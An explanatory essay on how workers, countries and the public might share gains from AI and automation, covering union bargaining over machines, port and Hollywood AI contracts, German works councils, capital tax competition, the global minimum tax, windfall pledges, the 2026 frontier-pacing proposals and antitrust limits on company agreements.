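Suppose a hospital has ten cleaners, pays each $20 an hour and gains $30 an hour from each. To attract an eleventh it would have to offer $21, and then pay the other ten $21 as well. The eleventh would cost $31 an hour (21 for herself and 10 in raises) and add only $30, so the hospital doesn't hire her and the others stay at $20. In general, an employer in this position pays

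wage = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which its workforce would grow if it raised pay by 1%. Here a 5% raise brings in 10% more cleaners, so e is 2 and the wage is two thirds of the marginal product. Real figures may not be far off. The economists Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in 2022 that the average American manufacturing plant pays about 65 cents for each dollar that its last worker adds.

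A union can raise pay in this situation without reducing the number of jobs. If it negotiates $25 for everyone, another cleaner costs the hospital $25 instead of $31, and hiring her becomes worthwhile. A negotiated wage above $30 would start to reduce the number of jobs.

Employers have some power over wages even in a large city. Looking for work takes time and the next job may be worse, so few people leave over slightly low pay. The employer also loses when someone leaves, because it has to recruit and train a replacement. Both sides therefore prefer to stay together across a range of wages, and bargaining decides where in that range the wage falls. A threat to strike can raise the wage further than one worker's threat to resign.

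### What a machine does to a strike threat

Economists usually describe such a negotiation with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash:

wage = outside option + bargaining weight × joint surplus

The outside option is what a worker gets without an agreement, for instance from another job. The joint surplus is what the two sides earn together if they agree, minus what they would get in total if they didn't. The bargaining weight is the fraction of this surplus that goes to workers. Nash's original solution gives each side half, and later versions allow one side to be more patient than the other.

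Suppose a port terminal earns $100 per hour of labour after all costs except wages, and nothing during a strike. Its dockers could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, so the surplus is $80. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the surplus evenly and the wage is $60. New machines then raise the terminal's earnings to $140 per hour of labour. The effect on wages depends on what the machines can do during a strike.

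| Dollars per hour of labour | Before | Machines stop without workers | Machines run partly alone | Machines run almost entirely alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal's earnings with workers | 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Terminal's earnings during a strike | 0 | 0 | 70 | 120 |
| Worker's outside option | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Joint surplus | 80 | 120 | 50 | 0 |
| Wage | 60 | 80 | 45 | 20 |
| Left for the owner | 40 | 60 | 95 | 120 |

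Automation enlarges the total, which raises the wage to $80 if the terminal still can't run without dockers. But it also lets the terminal keep earning through a strike, which lowers the wage. The wage rises only if machines add more to what the firm earns with its workers than to what it earns without them. In this example, it falls once the terminal can make more than $40 without dockers. Tougher bargaining can't fully offset this. In the fourth column, even a union that took the whole surplus would get only $70, and in the last column there is no surplus to take.

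Workers should therefore bargain before the machines arrive. Suppose their contract lets them refuse new equipment. If talks fail, the terminal carries on as before, and the worker gets $60 and the owner $40. If talks succeed, the machines add $40, which the two sides split evenly, so the worker gets $80 even if the machines could later run partly without workers. Without the right to refuse, she would get $45. Krier's AI agents could not get people paid for being replaced unless those people held a right they could sell, and a union contract is one way to create such a right.

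But when this contract expires, the machines will be in place and the dockers will be back at $45. Employers can withdraw a promise of jobs at the next negotiation, but it is much harder for them to take back pensions, shares and cash that workers have already received.

### Two bargains on the docks

In 1960, longshoremen on the American West Coast sold their right to refuse changes to how they worked. Their work rules had limited how much a crane could lift in a sling, made gangs handle some cargo more than once and fixed the number of men each job required. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change work methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". The union kept a minimum gang size for general cargo and a ban on speeding up individual workers. It also agreed that its members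 would keep working during most disputes while arbitrators settled them.

In return, the employers paid into a fund. They started it with $1.5 million already set aside and added $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million. The money guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week to men who lost work because of the changes, and financed other benefits, including early retirement. The guarantee did not cover hours lost in a recession. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

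Only men who were "fully registered" at the time qualified for the fund. It excluded casual dockers and anyone hired later, although the machines reduced the need for them too. Air Freight News reports that Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, who took part in the talks, concluded in 1979 that longshoremen had mostly accepted the new technology, partly because it made the work easier. But mechanisation was at the centre of a strike in 1971 and 1972 that closed the Pacific ports for 134 days.

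The employers' payment was a fixed sum, so when container traffic grew rapidly during the 1960s, the fund received none of the additional savings. On the East and Gulf coasts, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), obtained a royalty in 1960 that employers still pay on every ton of container cargo that its members do not pack or unpack. Because a royalty grows with container traffic, it is the better model for a technology whose eventual value nobody knows.

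The ILA bargained over automation again in 2024. Its members struck for three days in October, their first coastwide strike since 1977, and won a large raise, but returned to work before the automation dispute was resolved. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* attributes the employers' interest in automated equipment partly to a wish to weaken future strikes, which is consistent with the bargaining formula. The two sides settled in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline, and the union credited support from President-elect Trump.

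The *Master Contract* between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents port employers, raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour by October 2029. It bans remotely operated cranes for unloading ships, as well as fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning anything "devoid of human interaction". An employer must agree on staffing with the union before buying other new technology. If they can't agree within about six months, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay most machines and influence their staffing, but it can't veto them.

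The contract also allows more of the large semi-automated cranes that stack containers, which one person can operate remotely. It requires at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks, but existing installations, where employers have been assigning several cranes to one person, keep their current staffing. All these protections end with the contract in September 2030. Nearly 99% of those who voted approved it, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

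### Hollywood and the first AI clauses

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, when language models were just becoming able to draft a script. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer and its output cannot reduce a writer's credit. Studios must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but studios cannot require them to. Studios can still develop fewer scripts, but they cannot have a chatbot write a draft and then pay a writer less by calling the job a rewrite.

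The 2023 contract between the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios left open whether studios could use old scripts to train AI. The union returned to this issue in 2026 and won little. In its summary of the new four-year contract, WGA (2026) reports that the 2023 protections continue and that a studio must notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the studios refused to guarantee any, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

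This time the two sides agreed within weeks and without a strike (Fortune, 2026). Most minimum rates rise by about 11% over four years, and the studios will put an extra $280 million into the health fund, which was running short partly because the industry had cut jobs. The job cuts also left writers with worse outside options, which may explain some of the difference from 2023.

Hollywood's actors accepted a similarly qualified promise in 2026 about synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular actor. Producers say they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. The union can bargain over each planned use. How much this protects actors depends on whether saving an actor's fee counts as value.

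Elsewhere, unions have mostly won procedural terms. In August 2025, the health care company Kaiser Permanente and unions representing 62,000 of its workers agreed on a contract article on AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive agreement of its kind at a major American health care employer, with a role for workers at every stage, from choosing which problems AI should solve to training staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the parties reached the agreement. One lesson was that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them.

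At Kaiser, pay was harder to settle than AI. Maui Now reports two work stoppages, one lasting five weeks, and Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced only in April that employees had ratified the 52 local contracts. An employer that wants its workers to use AI can agree to consult them about it without giving up much.

A union in Ontario asked for a clause requiring 57 hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. An arbitration board refused in August 2026 because it found that the collective agreement's existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Hospital workers in Ontario cannot legally strike, so these 14,000 employees could only argue their case.

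The threat of a strike seems to have helped journalists at Reuters. Its American journalists authorised one in November 2026, after a year of talks, and then reached a tentative deal with a 12% raise and limits on AI (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). Seven employees of a Washington bookshop have a contract with some of the strongest wording, which allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace or displace human labour (Labor Heritage Foundation, 2026, *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*). The shop probably gave up very little by agreeing, since a language model can't do physical work such as shelving books.

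### Robots under German works councils

Contracts show what employers promised, but not what would have happened without a union. The best evidence on that comes from Germany, where workers in any plant with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. If the council objects to a dismissal, the employer can carry it out only by going to a labour court. The council also has a say over working hours and monitoring. It does not negotiate wages, though it can influence a worker's pay grade.

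*Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 while the others had none. It matched each worker in a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant without robots, based on pay, experience, occupation, industry, plant size and whether the plant had a works council. It then compared the effect of robots in plants with and without councils.

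- With a council, robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to still be at the plant three years later. Without one, robots did not improve retention.
- Without a council, older workers were about 3 points less likely to have any job three years after the robots came. Councils offset about 2 points of this.
- In the jobs most exposed to robots, councils prevented a wage loss of around 3.5%.

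Plants with works councils bought no fewer robots than other plants, but they bought better ones, trained more of their staff when the robots arrived and had faster productivity growth afterwards. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a firm that can't easily dismiss workers has less reason to buy a machine that is only slightly cheaper than they are. If so, councils discourage the mediocre automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo without requiring a tax office to identify it.

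Employees choose whether to set up a council, however, and plants that have one may also have better managers. Matching can't fully rule this out. Councils also made no difference to retention where replacements were hard to find, since firms there already wanted to keep their workers. A first industrial robot is a visible purchase that takes over fairly predictable tasks, whereas AI often arrives as an update to software the firm already uses, so a council has no obvious moment to step in.

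Seats on company boards appear to do less for workers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied a 1994 change in German law that exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees from giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Older stock corporations had to keep those seats. The seats had no detectable effect on wages or the labour share, although firms that kept them invested more in capital. Worker directors with a third of the votes can always be outvoted, which may be why they neither raised pay nor deterred investors.

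Giorgio Presidente found that countries with more labour-friendly institutions use more industrial robots, especially in industries where firms invest heavily in equipment that a strike could leave idle. This may mean that firms automate to escape strong unions. Robots might then weaken the unions. Becher and Stegmueller, in *Machines Against Workers*, argue that this effect varies, and that studies which estimate only an average miss the variation. Dauth and others had earlier found that robots in Germany reduced employment mainly in regions with low union membership.

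### Bargaining by firm, industry or country

Works councils and most American unions operate inside one company, so they can do nothing about the sales other firms lose when that company lays off workers. Bargaining for a whole industry covers more of those firms and stops rivals from undercutting a good contract. But in 1988 the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill argued that the industry is the worst level at which to set wages.

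If wages are half of costs, a 10% raise won by a union increases costs by 5%. If only one firm has to pay, it may lose a quarter of its sales by raising prices, so its union has to consider the jobs at risk. If every firm in the industry pays, customers can't go to a cheaper rival, and sales may fall by only 2 or 3%. The union can then demand more, and buyers in other industries pay for it through higher prices. A national federation is more careful, because its members are also the buyers. Calmfors and Driffill ranked industrial countries by how centralised their bargaining was, and found that the most centralised, such as Sweden, and the least centralised, such as Japan, had done better on employment than those in between.

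Their result depended on how they classified a few countries. David Soskice replied in 1990 that Japanese and Swiss employers coordinated wages closely behind the scenes, even though formal bargaining took place in firms. Once he counted both countries as coordinated, countries with more coordination did better. In *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019), the OECD compared its members from 1980 to 2015 and found higher employment and less wage inequality where unions and employers coordinated across industries than where each firm bargained alone. These correlations come from a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways, but they give little support to a general rule against industry bargaining.

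A sensible division would have an industry agreement set minimum pay and each workplace negotiate over machines and training. One German finding supports this. Plants where managers and the works council are at odds close more often than others, but not when an industry agreement covers them, perhaps because the agreement moves disputes over pay out of the plant.

### Who pays for a good contract

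Employers, economists and some workers object that a union serves the people who already have the jobs, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The 1960 fund excluded casual dockers, and the German study covers only people who had been at their plant for at least two years. In a shorter account of the same research, Findeisen and colleagues also report that councils kept earnings inequality down partly by limiting gains for employees outside production. Under the current port contract, a new docker starts at $30 an hour but reaches the top rate after four years.

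Customers pay too, but probably not much. If all 24,000 dockers worked 2,000 hours a year at the top rate, their full raise of $24 an hour would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or between $3 and $4 for each American. This estimate leaves out overtime and doesn't subtract the raise they would have had anyway. Keeping new machines out of ports could cost more. West Coast ports gained much more from containers in the 1960s than East Coast ports, where unions resisted. Growing trade with Asia explains much of that difference, but the only fully autonomous cranes in American ports today are also on the West Coast.

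Bargaining risks slowing adoption when the union negotiates after the firm has bought its equipment. Suppose machines add $40 an hour and cost $30. If the firm pays for them first and the union then claims half of the $40, the firm loses $10 and would have done better not to buy them. If the two sides negotiate first, they can deduct the cost and split the remaining $10. The port contract puts negotiation first for most equipment, but it bans some machines outright, however large the gain.

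Evidence on whether unions delay technology is mixed. The German works councils did not reduce the number of robots. In a 2016 survey, however, German workplaces with councils had less digital equipment than others, except where much of the work was physically demanding. Workers seem to welcome machines that reduce physical strain more than software that might be used to monitor them. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), from the port employers' group USMX, describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes and needed correspondingly more hours of union labour. The employers chose this single example, and the extra traffic may have come from another terminal, but the union eventually accepted cranes of that type.

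### Workplaces without a union

Low coverage is the hardest problem for this view. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and between 1 and 2% do in finance and professional services, where AI is spreading quickly. German works councils covered 41% of workers in 2015, but 9% of those in plants with 5 to 50 employees.

Writers, actors and journalists show that people who work with words and images can organise, but they had unions long before AI arrived. Office workers who start organising today have to win recognition and a first contract while their employer's software improves every few months, and each improvement makes a strike less damaging to the employer. The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make organising easier. The Center for American Progress favours bargaining by sector, which could also cover firms whose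 staff have never formed a union.

Coverage alone would not protect everyone. A company like Klarna, which shrinks by not filling empty posts, can keep a promise never to replace an employee with AI and still halve its workforce. A union would have to bargain over the number of posts, as the dockers did with their cranes, on behalf of people the company has not yet hired.

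## The case for agreements between AI companies and between countries

A union that wins a good contract cannot stop its employer from building the next data centre abroad, and a government that taxes machines heavily cannot stop companies from doing the same. An AI company that gave away much of its profit would have less to spend on its next model, which could put it behind rivals that gave away less. Supporters of wider agreements think many governments and companies would share more if they were sure others would too.

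### A tax game between two countries

Suppose two countries each have $100 billion of capital income and can tax it at either 30% or 20%. If they charge the same rate, capital stays where it is. If one country alone cuts its rate, some of the other's capital moves there. The table shows the tax each country collects, in billions of dollars.

| Share of capital that moves | Both charge 30% | One cuts alone: the cutter / the other | Both charge 20% |
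|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 each | 24 / 24 | 20 each |
| 40% | 30 each | 28 / 18 | 20 each |
| 60% | 30 each | 32 / 12 | 20 each |

If only 20% of the capital would move, each country does better by keeping its tax rate at 30% whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. If 40% would move, they are in a stag hunt, in which each country will cut its rate only if it expects the other to. If 60% would move, each does better by cutting its rate whatever the other does, and both end up with $20 billion when they could have had $30 billion. With these rates, the countries face a stag hunt when between a third and half of the capital would move, and a prisoner's dilemma when more than half would.

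The payoffs in the game consist only of tax revenue. Someone who agrees with Albrecht that workers bear much of a capital tax would see an agreement on a 30% rate as a cartel of governments, and would prefer tax competition.

### Why automation may make capital harder to tax

Trammell and Patel, who want a steep worldwide tax on capital, give three reasons for expecting full automation to make capital much more mobile than it is now.

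Owners rarely respond to a higher tax by moving equipment. They put new investment elsewhere and let the old machines wear out, so capital shifts between countries faster when it grows faster. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries and reinvests everything she earns. One country raises its tax, so she sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, she needs about eight years to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other (Trammell and Patel give a rounder figure of around a decade). At a return of 100%, she needs less than a year. Rapid progress also speeds up the shift by making old equipment obsolete sooner.

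Labour also keeps capital in place today. A chip factory needs thousands of skilled people, so its owner cannot simply choose the country with the lowest tax. If robots could run it, the factory could go almost anywhere with enough power. Finally, new technology might let companies put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's territory. That seems the weakest of the three reasons, because ships and satellites are registered in a country and their owners have to live in one.

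Trammell and Patel also expect penalties to become less effective. Today a tax haven has a small economy, so other countries can punish it with little loss to themselves. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might soon have a larger economy than all the others combined and could threaten anyone who tried to punish it. They offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and commit to penalties in advance.

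Most of this depends on returns far above today's and on machines that no longer need people. Until then, power lines, permits and reliable courts keep much capital in place. An owner may prefer a 25% tax in a stable country to no tax in one that might seize her data centre. Governments can also rely more on taxes that follow people, such as consumption taxes. But countries still have a reason to start early, because they can build an agreement on trust while the two-country game is a stag hunt, but will need penalties once it becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

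### The global minimum tax

Countries have already tried to agree on a minimum rate for one kind of capital tax. The global minimum tax, which governments negotiated through the OECD, applies to company groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. These groups must pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate, according to PKF Littlejohn's *Pillar Two in 2026*.

Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Under the 15% global minimum tax, it still owes €10 million. The host country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect the money under the income inclusion rule. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can use the undertaxed profits rule. The host therefore gains little from a low rate, and if it refuses to collect the top-up,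 another government gets the revenue. This helps solve the prisoner's dilemma because governments that take part gain revenue by enforcing the minimum against those that don't.

The rules have a gap that could matter for automation. They exempt profit equal to a share of a company's local payroll and equipment, eventually 5% of the value of each. A company with a €10 billion data centre would have €500 million of profit exempted each year, so countries can still use low taxes to compete for machines.

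American groups have a larger exemption. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced a "side-by-side" arrangement that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed on, according to RegFollower. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that it exempts groups with an American parent from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later. The stated reason is that the United States has its own minimum tax. But the American tax applies to a group's foreign income as a whole, so high taxes in Germany can offset very low ones in a haven. FACT Coalition, which campaigns for tax transparency, complains that the conditions precisely mirror existing American policy and so create an alternative floor. The United States is so far the only country that qualifies, according to A&O Shearman.

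RSM's *After the Side-by-Side Package* (2026) confirms that domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* therefore argues that the system has survived. A haven cannot waive its top-up tax for American groups alone, because the rules recognise only taxes that do not discriminate. But a haven where most investment is American could drop the tax entirely. Since most of the largest AI companies are American, the exemption weakens the rules where AI profits are likely to be highest.

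The exemption also bears out part of Trammell and Patel's fear long before full automation, because the country with the most to withhold successfully threatened the countries enforcing the rules. In 2025 the US Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the plan after the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption. As of June, Japan was the only G7 member that had written the arrangement into its law, according to ACT (2026), a lobby for American companies.

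In January 2024 the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 to $192 billion a year, or about $20 per person worldwide. The estimate predates the American exemption. Companies did not have to file their first full returns, for 2024, until mid-2026, so little is known yet about how much the tax actually raises.

There is some evidence that the minimum tax has slowed tax competition. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups in 2025, and Ireland now tops up its 12.5% rate to 15% for them. They probably wouldn't have done this alone. The average corporate tax rate worldwide is weaker evidence. It fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% around 2020 and has barely changed since, but it stopped falling before any country applied the minimum tax. Governments can also still compete with subsidies and tax credits. And a 15% floor is far too low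 to hold back the concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel expect.

### Countries without much capital

Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones because they had many workers with few machines. Suppose a worker produces $5,000 a year with old tools and $15,000 with imported ones. A foreign investor can take $4,000 of the increase and still leave $11,000, so the worker's employer can pay her far more than before. Trammell and Patel, following a 2021 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that full automation would end this catch-up growth. The investor's machines would produce as much without the worker, so her country would have nothing special to offer investors.

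Income would then depend mainly on what people own. If a rich country has $500,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $25,000, a 10% return gives the rich country $50,000 per person and the poor one $2,500. If both save the same share of this income, the rich country's income per person stays twenty times the poor country's, however fast they grow. People in the poor country could still become much better off than they are today, since $2,500 growing at 5% a year passes $10,000 after 29 years.

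Natural resources help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil, not the local workforce. But resources earn only a small share of world income, and in South Africa, Trammell and Patel's example, foreigners own about half of them.

Proposals for sharing AI's benefits across borders would give poorer countries access to AI systems and compute, the right to tax more of the profit, or money. Access is the easiest to provide, and cheap AI doctors or teachers could improve life a great deal in a country that has few of either. But access does not give people an income, and a company can withdraw it. Taxing rights are harder to get. The minimum tax lets a host country tax profit that a company books there, but an AI company can sell to people in Kenya without booking any profit there. A companion OECD plan would have let countries tax part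 of the profit that the largest companies make from local customers, but it never took effect. Many developing countries have turned to United Nations talks on a tax convention, but the United States left those talks in 2025.

If Trammell and Patel are right, shares in companies would be worth more to a poor country than a yearly payment of the same initial size, because the country could reinvest the returns. The shares would also be worth most early on. However, Trammell and Patel call redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global capital tax.

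### Companies in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of a race between AI companies, and it is about accidents. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the most capability left after this loss wins. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

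If the teams know one another's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, its level of safety is

safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. The team in second place could win by cutting its own safety to Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the highest level at which the second team would rather lose safely than win dangerously. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the AI is safe with a probability of only 20%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the probability rises to 50%.

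Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of one another's capability can all make disaster more likely. Their model is about safety and doesn't include workers, customers or prices. But enmity is linked to distribution because it depends on what the losers get. If the companies agreed that each loser would receive something worth 60% of victory, enmity would fall to 0.4, which would make the race safer. Such a deal would divide the gains among the shareholders of AI companies, however, and the public would benefit only from the added safety.

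The number of teams creates a conflict between avoiding disaster and sharing the gains broadly. In the model, an extra competitor can make disaster more likely, but in a market it tends to lower prices and spread the gains to customers. A government that reduced the field to two careful companies would also have to address their prices.

### What a slower rollout could do for wages

Agreements to slow AI down could also help people share in its benefits by giving capital and workers time to adjust. In the earlier worked example, AI suddenly became able to do 60% of tasks instead of 30%, and the wage took about 16 years to recover with capital growing at 5% a year. If the same abilities arrived gradually, at a pace that kept the wage steady, workers would avoid that fall in pay.

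| Year | Capital | Sudden: wage | Sudden: output | Gradual: tasks machines do | Gradual: wage | Gradual: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 30% | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 40% | 1.35 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 1.79 | 1.11 | 2.78 | 50% | 1.34 | 2.68 |
| 16 | 2.52 | 1.36 | 3.41 | 60% | 1.36 | 3.41 |

Workers avoid the whole slump and reach the same wage in year 16. The delay lowers output by about 11% at first, 7% in year 4 and 4% in year 9, a total loss of roughly nine months of output over the period. The loss could be larger, because the sudden advance doubles the return on capital, which encourages people to build machines. A gradual rollout gives them less incentive, so capital might grow by less than 5% a year and the adjustment might take longer.

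Supporters of transfers can reasonably reply that the sudden path produces 2.15 in year 0, enough for a government to bring workers back to 1.35 and leave owners with 0.80, up from 0.58 before AI arrived. Automating at once is better for both groups if the transfer happens, so the case for a slower rollout rests on doubt that it will.

Delay also causes harm that does not appear in wages or output. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people who are ill now would suffer from every year that a cure is delayed.

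### Pledges to share a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposes an agreement explicitly about distribution. An AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an unprecedented level, such as 1% of world output. The promise costs the company almost nothing when it signs, because such profits are so unlikely. It resembles the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz imagine, in which people settle the terms before they know who will win.

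World output is now around $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion a year. For comparison, the oil company Saudi Aramco made $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history. A company that had promised a fifth of everything above the threshold and earned $2.4 trillion would owe $240 billion, or about $29 for each person in the world. If it earned $12 trillion, it would owe about $260 per person, which would matter a great deal in the poorest countries. The clause is a safeguard against one company taking over a large part of the economy, so if ten companies earned $1 trillion each, none would owe anything.

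No leading AI company is known to have signed an agreement to share its gains from automation broadly. OpenAI came closest with its own rule, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and gave anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares instead. That stake may well be worth more to the nonprofit in most futures. But if profits are extremely large, which is the case the limit was meant for, most of the gains now go to investors. The reorganisation made it easier for OpenAI to raise money in competition with other companies, which also shows why a pledge is weak when the company that made it can rewrite it.

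According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks governments should respond to unemployment of around 10% with more unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. If unemployment rose beyond historic highs, the company would consider new taxes, a basic income or a public wealth fund. It also says it would pay its "fair share" if AI companies made transformative profits, but this doesn't commit it to a particular sum.

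### The pacing proposals of 2026

The agreements that AI companies discussed most in 2026 were about safety. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want these tools ready for later and are not asking anyone to slow down now.

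The signatories argue that no company can slow down by itself under intense competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma because whoever slows alone risks losing to companies and countries that do not. But if a company believes that a careless race could end in disaster for everyone, its situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which it would prefer to go slowly as long as the others did. It would then mainly need a way to check that they were doing so.

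In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies first give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could verify the companies' promises about the pace of development. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by early December there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

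In November Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace across the industry. The government could block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants a law because a single company that didn't take the same precautions as the others could endanger everyone.

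None of the five principles is about who gets the income from AI. In September, Amodei listed serious economic disruption among the dangers and argued that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate. But the proposed delays are in months, whereas wages in the worked example needed 16 years. Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of 14 days. Häggström, a critic who wants AI development to stop, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations of models might lead to dangerous capabilities, and six such waits would total 84 days. The plan slows the development of new models, but other firms could keep replacing workers with the models they already have.

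David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would suit the industry's biggest companies. He argues that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and that makers of small custom models can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $100 million. If rules did drive out small companies, the survivors would face less pressure to cut prices, and a safety law would have made the benefits of automation less widely shared.

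How far the charge applies depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, the most capable ones, which few small companies build. Fortune (2026) reports that in an earlier exchange in August, he replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. The waiting period fits that description, because it binds the company with the best model first and lets rivals catch up. Sacks has more reason to suspect the testing rules than the speed limit, because fixed compliance costs favour the largest companies. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, a smaller lead means less safety unless the speed limit also binds the followers.

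*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI bills now before Congress as serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

### What competition law allows

American law bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could fall into this group, because companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

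The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement with anyone. If every company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who could tell them all to pause after a failed test, they would have a better defence. Even then, one company's failure would hold back another's products. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead notes that the features that make a pact work, such as commitments, checks and penalties, would also prove in court that the companies had made one.

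A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies can also face private lawsuits and owe three times the damage. In September subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

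AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of big business also reject the request, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the competition experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it objects to a particular plan. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders companies to stop at certain thresholds, because companies would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

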